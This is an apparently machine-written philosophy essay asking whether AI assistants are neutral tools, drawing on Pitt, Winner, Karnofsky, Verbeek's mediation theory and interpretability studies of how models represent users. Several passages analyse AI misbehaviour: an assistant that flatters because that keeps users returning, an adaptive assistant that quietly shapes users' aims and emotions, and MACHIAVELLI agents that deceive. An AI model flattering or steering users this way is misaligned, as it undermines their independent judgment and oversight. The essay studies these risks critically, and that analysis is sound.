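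Under Miller's own test, an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function well and those features have no other reasonable justification. Bars that divide a city bench into single seats stop homeless people from sleeping on it, and Miller counts them as embodying hostility to the homeless. If the bars also helped elderly people to stand up, his principle would no longer apply. The test is therefore hard to apply to an assistant, because almost every feature has an innocent justification. Memory saves users from repeating themselves, and a warm tone makes the answers more pleasant to read.

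Heyndels also rejects neutrality, but thinks Miller's objection to Pitt is too weak. Miller argues, for example, that a danger sign embodies safety because only a sign with the right shape and reflectiveness can deliver the warning. Pitt could agree and still say that the painted metal itself is neutral. Heyndels thinks the mistake is to treat an artefact as a merely physical object. We can't tell that a car is broken from its weight and length alone, because a broken car is one that fails to do what it is for. Describing an artefact properly means describing its function, and researchers routinely identify functions. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood, since that effect explains why animals have hearts.

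Heyndels adds that artefacts can have functions nobody intended. A totem pole may remain in use because it strengthens a group's identity, even if no member of the group realises this. Similarly, if an assistant flatters because its developers kept the version that brought more users back, bringing users back is a function of the flattery, even if no engineer asked for it and no design document mentions it. To answer Pitt's challenge to point to the value, an investigator would look at the company's records of which versions it kept and why.

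### What Pitt can concede

Pitt's last defence is that "Machines don't make you do anything", and that people who say otherwise give themselves something to blame. Miller answers that a wall does make people walk around it. He adds that calling technology neutral can serve just as well as an excuse, since arms dealers say they merely supply neutral tools. Albert Speer, Nazi Germany's armaments minister, later wrote that he had exploited technicians' "often blind devotion" to their tasks, and he attributed that devotion to the apparent moral neutrality of technology.

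Pitt's position would not have excused Speer, however. In *Ethical Colonialism*, Pitt (2004) argued that discussions of technology should concentrate on the people making decisions, and designers make many of those decisions. If Winner's history is right, Pitt can condemn Moses and agree that the overpasses are low because Moses was a racist. He denies only that the racism is also in the overpasses, so the disagreement is much smaller than the slogan about guns suggests.

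Miller still has a good reason to care about it, because artefacts outlast the people who made them. Taking Winner's history as true, he says that the overpasses still keep buses out, although attitudes to race have changed enormously since Moses built them. The point applies less well to AI, because a company can change an assistant's behaviour overnight. But only the company can do so, and a user who dislikes the values in the assistant's design may still be stuck with them.

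### Machines that rank their options

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) argue in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that AI is a counterexample to Pitt's claim that technology is neutral, even by his own standards. In their view, a critic of neutrality has to show that a technology's design alone gives good reason to expect its effects to align with a value. The critic doesn't have to show that values are literally inside a bridge, which they point out nobody believes.

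Swoboda and Lauwaert then turn to Pitt's definition, on which values rank states of affairs and motivate people to bring about the better ones. An artificial agent, unlike a bridge, ranks its options and acts on the ranking. If the ranking follows a moral value, they argue, the agent embodies that value. Swoboda and Lauwaert require the agent to have a model of morality that guides its choices, so good behaviour alone would not be enough. A cash machine, for example, reports balances honestly, but it simply follows instructions and contains no representation of honesty.

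Their evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games in which Pan and colleagues labelled actions for killing, deception, manipulation, theft and other wrongs. They took an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect achievements in the games and gave a version of it an "artificial conscience", a language model that scored each available action for immorality. A high score lowered the reward the agent expected from an action, making the agent less likely to choose it. This version behaved better than the original in ten categories and worse in three: deception, betrayal and trespassing. Pan and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 play with and without an instruction to be altruistic and not to lie, steal or harm others. The instructed version was marginally worse on deception and better on everything else. A version also told to ignore achievements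 behaved best overall.

These results meet Swoboda and Lauwaert's standard for some values. Someone who knew that an agent had an artificial conscience would have good reason to expect less killing, but not to expect honesty, which is one of the values Swoboda and Lauwaert say AI can embody. They suggest that the conscience's training data did not clearly label white lies as immoral, but they could not check this.

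The GPT-4 result is also ambiguous, because the same trained model behaved better or worse depending on an instruction somebody typed. If the system is the trained model, then the instruction belongs to its use, and Pitt could cite the experiment in his favour. If the system includes its developer's standing instructions, the experiment supports Swoboda and Lauwaert. So the dispute about values, like the dispute about agency, depends on what we count as part of the system.

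Pitt could also object that an immorality score is not an endorsement. People labelled the training scenarios, and the score reflects their endorsements much as a blueprint reflected Moses's. Swoboda and Lauwaert would reply that they care about the role values play in a decision, and do not claim that the machine has beliefs or desires. No experiment could settle this disagreement, and not much depends on it. Value alignment, the project of making AI systems act in line with human values, could still be conceptually possible if the neutrality thesis were true, although Swoboda and Lauwaert worry that it would not be. Pitt could accept a machine that reliably does what its designers value without valuing anything itself.

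Swoboda and Lauwaert restrict their argument against neutrality to agents that pursue goals without direct supervision. With other machine learning systems, they say, a person typically stands between the output and its moral effects, and can compensate for the system's lack of moral competence. This is close to Karnofsky's view of tool AI, so their argument does not count against his proposal.

The older objections also apply to tool AI, since they concern objects such as dikes and benches, which don't make decisions either. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) state the most general version in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*: any technology used on a large scale makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. This is true of a map program that only displays routes, because a faster route that it recommends to thousands of drivers will become busier. But this is a weak sense of "not neutral"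 that even Pitt could accept.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls an AI system "just a tool" may mean that the system has no goals of its own, that its design favours no values, or that using it does not change people's values. People who have established one of these claims often assume the other two.

Winner's overpass shows that a design can favour a value even if the artefact has no goal. On his account, the overpass favours car owners over bus passengers because buses are too tall to pass under it. If the bus company bought lower buses, they could pass under it freely. A guard posted by Moses to keep the passengers out would look for another way to stop them. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the guard differs from the overpass because his behaviour would change if its effects changed.

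An artefact without goals can also change what people value. Judges at the early modern Olympics decided sprint races by eye. Miller notes that soon after photo-finish cameras became available, officials had to use them. The camera raised the standard for judging a race responsibly.

Karnofsky's argument that a tool has no motive to trick its user depends only on what goals the tool has. A critic can fairly say that a route planner that ranks routes by time and ignores scenery is not neutral, but that bias gives it no reason to mislead the driver. To argue from biased design to deception, the critic must also show that the system selects its outputs for their effect on the user. This is sometimes true, as when developers train a system on whether customers return, but the evidence has to come from how they trained that system. The general truth that technology is value-laden is not evidence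 for it, because it applies equally to dikes, which do not select outputs at all.

A tool without a goal can still treat people unfairly. Miller describes an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but failed to track a black man's, though it had no motive to ignore him. Karnofsky's argument was about machines that work against their users in pursuit of a goal, and he did not claim that a tool would be fair.

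His condition that the user supplies the aim requires somewhat more. Whenever a user leaves something unsaid, the designer's values fill the gap. A map program, for example, defaults to the fastest route. This does little damage as long as the user can see the default and change it. That is harder for the woman who asks her assistant whether to leave her job. An answer that starts with her mortgage reflects a different view of what matters in a life than one that starts with her exhaustion. Neither view appears on a settings page, and she may not notice that the answer reflects one.

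The claim that using a tool doesn't change people's values matters most for the user's check on the output. Novels and friends change what people value, and a tool that never did so would have to be almost useless, so the claim is far too strong if taken literally. The check requires only that the user's standard for judging an answer be reasonably independent of the system that produced it. If months of conversation with the assistant have made the woman more cautious, a cautious answer will look right to her, and her approval will be poor evidence that it is right. This can happen even if the assistant has no goal and its designers had no opinion about caution.

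Philosophers disagree about whether to call technology itself manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some regard "manipulative technologies" as shorthand for manipulative uses of technology by people, while others would treat advanced AI systems as manipulators for regulatory purposes. The choice affects whom a user should blame, but not whether the user can still judge the system's advice.

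### Recent defences of AI as a tool

Recent defenders of the tool view mostly defend the claim about goals. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan objects to treating AI as either a rival or a collaborator, because an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on its own conduct, and machines currently cannot do these things. Margaryan concludes that AI should be an advanced tool, with a person "at the helm" who uses it for their own purposes.

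The essay does not defend neutrality, though. Margaryan warns that people may come to depend on the logic that AI tools encode, and that this logic may diminish their autonomy. So Margaryan accepts that a tool's design can favour some ways of living and that using it can weaken the person in control. This position is consistent, but it makes "AI is a tool" closer to a demand than a description. Whether a particular user is still in control is a factual question about her and the system, and denying that the system is an agent doesn't answer it.

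Holtgrave, in *An Agent or a Tool?* (*Contemporary Aesthetics*, 2025), argues that people see agency in AI because they don't know how to use it. He compares them to someone who burns their hair with a toaster and learns nothing by blaming the toaster's agency. He also imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints on command. Its results are often unexpected at first, but the painter gradually learns which instructions lead to which results. Visitors to the gallery complain that a robot made the picture, but the painter, who can now predict and direct what the robot does, regards it as a complicated brush.

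Holtgrave takes his account of tools from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. A hammer is a tool because of its place among nails, boards and walls, which nobody could discover by inspecting the hammer alone. AI becomes a tool in the same way, when a doctor uses it to reach a diagnosis that then guides treatment. Holtgrave accepts that, on this account, one thing can be both a tool and an agent, and gives the example of a labourer on a building site. This overlap makes his category unsuitable for Karnofsky's purpose. A labourer can lie to the foreman, so being a tool in this sense doesn't ensure that something lacks goals of its own.

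His point about practical knowledge is more useful. A photographer can learn what a camera will do without understanding its physics, and Holtgrave thinks users can learn to handle opaque AI systems through similar experience, even when chance affects the output. But a camera does not build a model of the photographer, as an assistant with memory does of its user. To use the assistant with the painter's skill, the woman would have to know what it has inferred about her and how this affects its answers.

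The painter can also compare the canvas with what he wanted. Holtgrave himself doubts that artists usually work this way. He says they tend to proceed one step at a time and let the material influence what they make, so their intentions develop along the way. Painters may welcome this, and people who talk through a hard decision often want something similar. But oil paint behaves the same way regardless of what has influenced the painter before, whereas the assistant's next reply may depend on what has influenced its user.

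## How technologies shape what their users want

Karnofsky's tool starts from a goal that the user gives it. Philosophers of mediation study how using a technology shapes what a person perceives, does and wants, and they doubt that people's goals are as independent of their tools as this implies. In their view, people often work out what they want, or come to want it, while using the tools they have. If so, a tool may have helped form the goal that its user gives it.

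The theory grew out of phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes how the world appears in experience. Its main figures are the American philosopher Don Ihde and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who also drew on the French sociologist Bruno Latour. All three based their arguments on particular devices.

### Ihde's four relations

Ihde asked what a person attends to while using a device. A dentist examining a tooth with a steel probe feels the tooth and hardly notices the probe. *More than a tool* (Vacura, 2025) gives this as Ihde's simplest example of a technology. It is an embodiment relation, because the device becomes part of how the user's body senses things. Hearing aids work the same way once the wearer is used to them. In a passage quoted by Nørskov, Ihde wrote that the technology then becomes "maximally 'transparent.'"

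A thermometer never becomes transparent in this way. Someone indoors reads a number and learns that it is cold outside without feeling cold. Ihde called this a hermeneutic relation, after the study of interpretation, because the user has to read the device and trust that it represents the world correctly. The course platform FutureLearn sets out Ihde's formulas for the two relations, in which the brackets show what forms a unit during use:

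`embodiment: (human – technology) → world`

`hermeneutic: human → (technology – world)`

In an alterity relation, the user deals with the device itself, as people do with a cash machine or a robot. In a background relation, nobody pays attention to the device, but it still shapes the situation. *What Things Do (Part 4)*, a review of one of Verbeek's books, gives heating as an example.

A driver mostly has a hermeneutic relation to a route planner, since she reads the screen to learn about the roads. A user relates to an assistant with a memory in more ways than this. A woman wondering whether to leave her job talks to it much as she would to a person, and she also reads its account of her situation. The facts it has stored about her affect each reply without appearing in it. Karnofsky's idea of checking the output applies only to her reading of the account, which she can compare with what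 she knows.

Each of these devices also makes some things easier to notice and others harder. A thermal camera shows heat escaping through a wall but not the colour of the front door. A radio telescope detects radiation that no eye can see, so astronomers have no unaided view to compare with the images it produces.

### A gun and the person holding it

Ihde's examples mostly concern perception. Latour (1999), in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, made a similar claim about goals, using the argument over whether guns or people do the killing. He imagined an angry person who is too weak to take revenge unaided and picks up a gun. The person may still pursue the original goal, in which case the gun was just a tool. Or the gun's function may determine what the person does. Latour thought a third outcome was more common, in which a new goal appears that matches neither, as when someone who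 wanted only to injure an enemy picks up a gun and then wants to kill.

Latour therefore attributed the shooting to the person and the gun together. He thought action in general belongs to such combinations, and remarked that B-52s do not fly, "the U.S. Air Force flies". He also held that the person and the gun change each other. A sporting gun, for example, becomes a weapon when somebody aims it at a person. But this changes only the gun's role, and its mechanism stays the same for the next person who picks it up. An assistant that has stored months of one person's conversations has changed more literally.

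The story illustrates how a tool could change a goal, but Latour gave no evidence that picking up a gun actually changes people's goals in this way. Verbeek's main example, from medical practice, is more persuasive.

### What ultrasound does to expectant parents

Verbeek (2008) argued in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* that people and technologies shape each other, and that neither is fully formed before they interact. At the time, pregnant couples in the Netherlands could have two routine ultrasound scans. The first, at 10 to 12 weeks, dated the pregnancy and estimated the risk of Down's syndrome from the thickness of a fold at the back of the fetus's neck. The second, at 20 weeks, checked for physical defects when Dutch law still allowed abortion under certain conditions.

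An ultrasound scanner turns reflected sound into a picture, and someone has to decide how that picture will look. An 11-week fetus is a few centimetres long but can look as big as a newborn on the screen. It also seems to float, because the picture leaves out the mother's body. Verbeek argued that this encourages parents to see the fetus as a separate person, whom they can name once they know its sex. The scan's measurements also make it a possible patient, with risks that somebody ought to monitor.

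The scan changes the parents' position too. Verbeek wrote that detecting a defect turns "expecting a child" into "choosing a child", since the parents must then decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Declining the scan is also a choice, and one that people may have to defend in a society where nearly everyone has it. Even couples who want only a due date find it hard not to search the practitioner's face for signs of bad news.

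Verbeek said that ultrasound can encourage abortion by revealing a defect, or discourage it by strengthening the parents' attachment. But he cited a Dutch newspaper report that the 20-week scan appeared to have increased abortions for less severe defects such as a harelip. After a worrying first scan, parents who want to be certain about Down's syndrome need an amniocentesis, which he said caused a miscarriage in about 1 case in 250. For many who have the test, the risk of losing a healthy child is greater than the risk that the child has Down's syndrome. Verbeek inferred that these parents had come to value certainty enough to accept that risk.

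The scanner has no goal and stores no model of the parents' hopes. If it can still help shape what they want, then a system could meet Karnofsky's other conditions but fail the one about aims.

### An argument against the user-supplied aim

Neither Verbeek nor Latour was writing about tool AI, but their work suggests a short argument against it:

1. Tools help to form the aims they serve.
2. The condition that the user supplies the aim assumes that her aims come from outside the tool.
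3. Therefore, the condition fails.

A sceptic could accept everything Verbeek reports about ultrasound and still deny the first premise. Perhaps the parents wanted a healthy child all along, and the scan only gave them new information and new options. Illies and Meijers (2014), in *Artefacts, Agency, and Action Schemes*, describe the influence of artefacts in roughly this way. They define an action scheme as the set of actions open to someone, each more or less attractive to her. The effect of a speed bump, for example, depends on what the driver already wants. It makes driving fast less attractive to a doctor who is late for work, because she doesn't want to damage the car. But if the car is precious to her husband and she hates him, she may speed up.

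*How artefacts influence our actions* explains artefacts' influence through people's reasons. Facts about an artefact change what someone has reason to do, which helps explain why people sometimes ignore a device that its designers expected to influence them.

This works well for speed bumps, but only partly for ultrasound. Wanting a healthy child does not settle whether to end a pregnancy because of a cleft lip, or how much risk of miscarriage to accept for the sake of certainty. Parents did not need a view on either question before the scan existed, but now they have to form one while looking at an enlarged picture and a list of measurements. So the first premise is plausible for specific aims, at least in some cases, even if people's most general aims stay the same. Specific aims matter here because they are what people ask tools to help with.

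Some evidence also comes from chatbots. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which people chatted for a month with a bot called Day. In one study, Day's software inferred each participant's values from the conversations, and the researchers compared the results with the participant's answers to a standard 57-item questionnaire. The two correlated moderately, at about 0.58. Five of the 20 participants preferred the software's description of their values to their own answers.

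For one of the five, this was a correction, because she had misread questions that the software had interpreted properly. But some participants found the software's written reasoning so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves, and several noticed themselves doing it. One thought the software might have found what she really believed rather than what she wanted to believe. The researchers worried that such a system could also persuade people of positions they do not hold. Their results do not show whether the software revealed participants' beliefs or changed them, and the participants had no obvious way to tell.

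Whether the second premise is true depends on what it means for a user to supply an aim. In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky allowed the user to change her goal after seeing the program's first answer, so he did not require aims to be fixed beforehand. On the loosest reading, a user supplies any goal she states, however she came to have it. The second premise is then false, but requiring users to supply the aims offers no protection, because a program that had spent a year persuading her to adopt the goal would meet the requirement. On the strictest reading, the tool must have had no influence on her aims. The premise is then true, and hardly any tool that people use for long meets the requirement.

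A reading between these is closer to the condition's purpose of preventing goals that nobody chose. A tool may influence a user's aims, as long as she can recognise the influence and do something about it. Verbeek described freedom in similar terms, drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault's studies of ancient ethics. According to Foucault, the Greeks and Romans tried to shape their sexual passions rather than simply obey prohibitions. Verbeek thought people could treat technology in the same way, and that freedom lies in how they deal with influences they cannot escape. For example, expectant parents can ask only for the due date at a scan. They can learn the risk so that they can prepare for a child with health problems, but refuse amniocentesis. They can also choose to have every test after thinking about it, or refuse scans altogether.

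On this reading, the conclusion does not follow for tools in general. Parents who know how ultrasound shapes expectations can still, with effort, supply their own aims.

### If hammers mediate too

Every tool influences its user's aims to some extent, so a critic who objected to tool AI on the grounds that any such influence is too much would be objecting to all tools. Ihde observed that a fountain pen is slow, which gives writers time to think a sentence over, whereas a word processor encourages them to rewrite. Both affect what a writer tries to say. Hammers presumably make people readier to build with nails. An argument that applies equally to a pen, a hammer and a superhuman adviser gives no reason to be more careful with the adviser. It also can't help anyone choose between two designs for an AI system, which was the purpose of the tool AI category.

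Verbeek would not have wanted mediation theory to be used to condemn technologies for changing people's values. He criticised the idea that ethics should keep technology from interfering with human life, because human life and moral standards already depend on technology. For example, critics once condemned anaesthesia on moral and theological grounds, but now it would be immoral to operate without it. Showing that a technology changed people's values is therefore not enough to show that it harmed them.

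A critic also cannot assume that older tools have only slight or accidental effects. Some laws require a woman to have an ultrasound and be shown the images before an abortion. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* examines the presumption behind these laws, that seeing the fetus changes how a woman might act towards it. Legislators were relying on the images to influence her decision, even though the ultrasound device does not adapt to anyone.

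One argument for singling out AI is that it affects so much of life. Michael Sacasas, who writes a newsletter on technology and culture, argues in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026) that AI is an environment. People can put a tool down, but an environment changes how they perceive things, however carefully they behave inside it. He quotes the philosopher Antón Barba-Kay, who compares AI to drugs that "transform the very conditions of our choosing and thinking". Breadth probably matters, since a hammer has nothing to do with most of its owner's decisions. But Sacasas says the same about electronic and digital media in general, and language and schooling are at least as pervasive. His evidence about careful users is also thin. One reader at a very large company told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell good options from merely safe ones.

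Vacura traces five stages in the history of tools, from sticks and hammers through levers and engines to neural networks. He says the last stage breaks with the earlier ones because neural networks are partly autonomous, opaque and unpredictable. These differences are real, but they don't concern how a tool affects its user's aims. For example, a neural network that forecasts hurricanes is opaque, but it gives everyone on the coast the same forecast and learns nothing about what they want.

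*Co-Disclosing the Computer* (Rost, 2026) describes a computer with no fixed applications, in which a language model interprets what the user is trying to do and builds the software around it. For example, a user sketches a garden on a tablet, and a slider for the seasons appears. When she draws an oval for a pond, the system adds ripples and a note that a pond of this depth may need a filter. She had not asked for a filter and may not have thought about the pond's depth, but now she has to decide about both. The system infers an aim that is only half formed, and its suggestions help to complete it. A hammer does not shape its owner's aims in this way, because it does not change in response to them.

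### What adaptation adds

Suppose an ultrasound scanner adapted to the mother. It would record what frightened her at each appointment. During the next scan, it would show the face for longer because she smiled at it, and move the neck measurement to a later screen because numbers upset her. After each visit, it would revise these choices based on how she responded. An ordinary scanner also affects how parents see the fetus, but what it shows depends on the fetus and the settings, not on the mother's fears.

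The imaginary scanner has a model of one person, adjusts to her as she watches, and uses her reactions to correct itself. None of these features is worrying in every case. An optician measures a customer's eyes, makes lenses to fit them, and corrects the prescription by asking which of two lenses makes the letters sharper. Nobody thinks this undermines the customer's aims. The lenses don't change what she counts as sharp, and other people can confirm that she has read the chart correctly.

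An assistant that adapts to what a user wants can also change what she wants through its replies. If months of cautious advice have made her more cautious, her warm reactions to that advice will confirm the assistant's estimate that she is cautious, and it will give her more cautious advice.

A technology's influence is also harder to learn about when the technology adjusts in real time. People can learn how a tool that stays the same behaves, even if they can't see inside it. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) cites gig workers who found ways to take advantage of Uber's surge pricing without seeing the algorithm. Ultrasound machines do much the same thing to everyone, so parents can compare scans and Verbeek could write about ultrasound in general. Users of adaptive assistants can't compare experiences as easily, because each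 assistant has adapted to its own user.

Interviews about the chatbot Day suggest how much it matters that users can compare their conversations with other people's. Participants first went through their own conversations, then read anonymised extracts from other people's, so that they could separate what was peculiar to them from what Day did with everyone. The researchers then revealed the user profiles, stored memories and conversational goals behind the replies, a more thorough explanation than ordinary users usually get. Eleven of the 22 participants said that Day had its own agenda. In a sense they were right, because the researchers had given it goals, such as drawing people into deeper conversation. After the reveal, all the participants reinterpreted what had happened, but they still said things like "Day wanted depth".

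With these additions, the argument no longer applies to every tool:

1. The assistant's replies help to form some of the user's aims.
2. The assistant estimates those aims partly from her reactions to earlier replies, and chooses later replies to suit its estimate.
3. So the aims it serves come partly from its own earlier replies.
4. The user cannot recognise this influence well enough to correct for it.
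5. Therefore, she does not supply those aims in the sense that the condition requires.

Glasses do not satisfy the first premise, and a hammer does not satisfy the second because it does not estimate anything. The argument also does not require the assistant to have a goal of its own.

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, and it will be true of some products but not others. Longo and Kudina reject the common picture of users as passive victims of algorithms. They note that people who ask ChatGPT to describe them interpret the description, argue with it, edit it and show it to others. A user who does this can recognise and correct a good deal, because she asked for the description and can see it. But when an assistant uses its estimate of her mood to choose a gentler opening sentence, she has no description to argue with. A company could make the fourth premise less true by showing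 users what it has stored about them and how this affected a reply.

A good teacher would satisfy the first three premises, and perhaps the fourth. Pupils form some of their aims at school, and they often can't tell how a teacher has changed them. So the argument does not prove that an adaptive assistant is harmful. But parents who leave a child with a teacher depend on the teacher's motives, and on other adults to notice if something goes wrong. Karnofsky's proposal was attractive because it was supposed to make the machine's motives irrelevant. If the user no longer supplies the aim independently, her safety depends again on how the system chooses its replies and on who checks them.

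### Do artefacts need intentions?

Critics of mediation theory have mostly attacked its claims about morality. Verbeek concluded that moral agency "is distributed over both humans and technological artifacts". Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, reconstructed his reasoning as three premises and rejected them all: artefacts actively shape people's lives, people and technologies no longer exist separately, and technologies have intentionality, meaning they are directed at something.

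On their view, artefacts affect people but are passive, and the active party is whoever decides to make or sell them. People and technologies exist separately, since a solar-powered satellite would go on existing if everyone died. One thing can influence another and still be separate from it, as the Pope is from the many people whose moral opinions depend partly on what he says. Artefacts can also influence people without having intentions. A path through an Alpine valley, for example, makes walkers more likely to go one way.

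Illies and Meijers agree that a person with a pistol is not a new moral agent, and point out that courts do not punish the pistol. They argue that moral agency requires an ability to understand and weigh moral reasons, which neither the pistol nor the person and pistol together acquire. They still think that designers have a second-order responsibility for the options they create or remove for other people. Peterson and Spahn object that this theory covers too much, because volcanoes and flowers also change people's options. Illies and Meijers reply that responsibility arises only where a change is linked to somebody's intentional action.

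Verbeek answered the charge about intentions by attributing intentionality to people and artefacts in combination. He thought an artefact's contribution could not exist without human intentions to support it. FutureLearn's course adds that recognising the moral significance of things gives designers and users more to take responsibility for, and does not mean blaming cars for accidents.

The critics seem to be right about moral agency, at least for scanners and pistols. But the argument about aims requires only that artefacts influence what people want, and Peterson and Spahn accept that technologies often have important effects on people that are hard to foresee. Their point about who is active also helps distinguish the assistant from a scanner, though they may not have intended this. A manufacturer decides how an ultrasound image will look, but no engineer decides that the assistant should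 be gentler with this woman on this night. Illies and Meijers allow that artificial intelligence may eventually require new concepts of agency.

Peterson and Spahn's most relevant objection is that Verbeek confuses how people arrive at a judgement with whether the judgement is justified. An aim that someone formed with a machine's help may be excellent, so not every influence should be treated as damage. But even when the aim is excellent, the user's check on the output still needs a standard reasonably independent of the assistant.

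### Telling good mediation from bad

If all tools influence their users, a theory of mediation should help people decide which influences to accept, but critics doubt that Ihde and Verbeek's theory can. *Beyond the means?* (2025), a critique from Radboud University, traces this problem to their break with Heidegger. He thought that modern technology has an essence that leads people to treat everything, including themselves, as a resource. Ihde and Verbeek dropped this sweeping claim in order to study particular devices. The critique argues that doing so undermined their normative aims, and that their concept of mediation shows the continuing appeal of the view they meant to replace, which treats technology as an instrument.

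The critique does identify a gap, because we can describe how ultrasound turns parents into decision-makers without establishing whether they are better off. But Heidegger's essence of technology may not fill that gap. If all modern technology shares this essence, it won't help us tell a good assistant from a bad one either.

Verbeek's 2008 article contains a partial reply. He thought that people could still use standards from older ethical theories to ask what kind of person they want technology to help them become. Parents might accept prenatal screening because a serious illness would affect their other children, or refuse it because they believe that nobody may end an unborn life. But Verbeek also thinks that technology changes moral standards, as anaesthesia did, so people judge technology's influence by standards that it has influenced.

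People can still judge a technology that has shaped what they want when its influence is slow and public. Doctors, churches and patients argued about anaesthesia for years, and the technology did not adapt to each of them as they argued. A person who relies on one AI assistant can still consult friends, old diaries and books, but she has much less to go on if she also relies on the assistant to judge whether it has been good for her.

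### Emotion, and the question about the job

People judge their situation partly through their feelings, which mediation theorists have paid little attention to. Bergamin and Roeser (2025), in *Technological Mediation of Emotional Practices*, try to fill this gap with examples from healthcare. They treat emotions as a fallible but often informative source of moral insight, and as something people practise together. Nurses, patients and relatives gradually adjust their feelings to one another, a process Bergamin and Roeser call attunement. An AI system that takes part in decisions can disturb this attunement. A patient told that she needs a biopsy may react differently if the recommendation comes partly from software rather than from her doctor alone. Bergamin and Roeser call such disturbances "emotional glitches" and argue that they reveal influences people otherwise overlook.

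One of Day's users experienced a glitch of this kind. She had built up a warm friendship with the bot in Italian when it suddenly forgot everything and switched gender. She felt that she had lost her "bestie", and the failure made her notice that she had been talking to a research instrument. The better an assistant adapts to its user's mood, the fewer glitches there will be to make the user notice what they are talking to.

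The exhaustion of the woman who cannot face another week at work tells her something about her situation. It may mean that the job is bad for her or that she needs a holiday, and she has to work out which. An assistant that has learned to soothe her may make her feel better but leave her less able to tell. It may also have helped to make leaving a question at all. Once it asked whether she had ever considered leaving, staying became a choice she had to justify, much as offering expectant parents a scan makes declining it a choice they have to justify. A printed careers questionnaire could have asked the same thing, but the assistant could also bring up her happier sister when, judging by earlier conversations, this was most likely to move her.

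Verbeek's approach suggests that she should decide how to use the assistant before she needs its advice. She might let it calculate how long her savings would last, but discuss the decision only with people who knew her before she had it. She could write down what she thinks before asking, or ask the same question with its memory on and then off, and compare the two replies. She would learn from the comparison what the stored facts add to tonight's answer, but not how months of earlier answers have affected the way she judges both replies.

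## How AI systems model a user's emotions and desires, and with what effect

An assistant with its memory switched off still adapts to its user, because a language model can infer a good deal about someone from a single message. Researchers have begun to locate and alter these inferences inside models. Others have measured how taking advice from such systems, or chatting with them for weeks, affects people. These results bear on Karnofsky's condition that the user can check an answer and reject it.

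### From a message to a reply

Suppose the woman who dreads another week at work writes, "I can't face Monday. Should I just quit?" The assistant's software first assembles the text the model will read. This usually includes the developer's instructions, some stored notes about her manager, mortgage and sister, and the conversation so far. In many products, memory is just saved text that the software gives the model again.

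The model converts each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations. It then revises these lists in a series of layers, which mix in information from the surrounding text. After a few layers, the numbers for "quit" can reflect that she means quitting a job rather than smoking.

Some of the numbers a language model computes come to carry information about the person writing, although nobody programs them to. Language models learn by predicting how texts continue, and *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) points out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. A model that represents the customer's mood will therefore predict the next sentence better.

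Finally, the model uses the activations to compute a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Write m for the stored notes, c for the conversation and y for the reply. The model draws its reply from the distribution

`p(y | m, c)`

and its user model is whatever part of the activations carries information about her. To find out whether the reply depends on that part, a researcher can leave m and c alone, alter only those activations, and see whether y changes.

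### Reading the user model and rewriting it

An early demonstration came from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. Two language models played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, producing 13,900 conversations. Chen and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results:

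`p(attribute) = σ(x · θ)`

Here x is the list of 5,120 activations, θ is the list of weights, and σ turns the sum into a probability. On conversations not used in training, the best probes identified the attribute correctly 94% to 98% of the time.

The team also altered the model's activations by repeatedly adding the direction that a probe had learned for an attribute, such as low socioeconomic status. They asked the model 30 questions for each attribute, and GPT-4, a stronger model, correctly identified which kind of user the altered answers suited for 93% to 100% of the questions. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the unaltered model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers added the direction for low status, it replied that there were no direct flights.

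Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, has since shown that the accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Garg trained an ordinary classifier on the wording of the same conversations, without using the language model's activations, and it was right 92% to 98% of the time, about as often as the probes. The role-played users' wording revealed what the probes were trained to detect, so a probe could succeed by picking up their vocabulary. Garg concludes that the figures neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users.

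This criticism doesn't undermine the evidence from the altered answers, but that evidence has another weakness. Pushing the activations towards "poor" shows that the model can write for a poor user, but it may not do so without that intervention. An incident in the same study suggests that the model does adapt its answers without being pushed. A man who kept getting suggestions of dresses looked at a display of the probes' readings and found that they wrongly classified him as a woman, which matched the answers he was getting.

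In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided role-play by using about 27,000 real conversations, along with 31,000 prompts written to get around models' safeguards. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about each user, such as the user's likely continent or level of trust in AI. They then trained one small component to compress a model's activations into 128 numbers, and another to write those numbers into a second copy of the model that had not been given the conversation. If the second copy gives the same answers as the first, the 128 numbers must contain what the first copy had inferred about the user.

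Altering these numbers in one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its answers about the user 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. Attributes that the researchers had not targeted also changed 37% of the time. Still, lowering a user's inferred income led the model to suggest cheaper travel, and changing the user's inferred intentions affected whether it refused the same harmful request. Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on users who state their attributes outright did poorly on natural conversation, which supports Garg's suspicion about the earlier figures.

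Their method measures how the model represents the user, which may differ from who the user is. The model adapts its answers to that representation, so a woman it wrongly represents as poor will get the answers it gives poor users.

### Emotions in the activations

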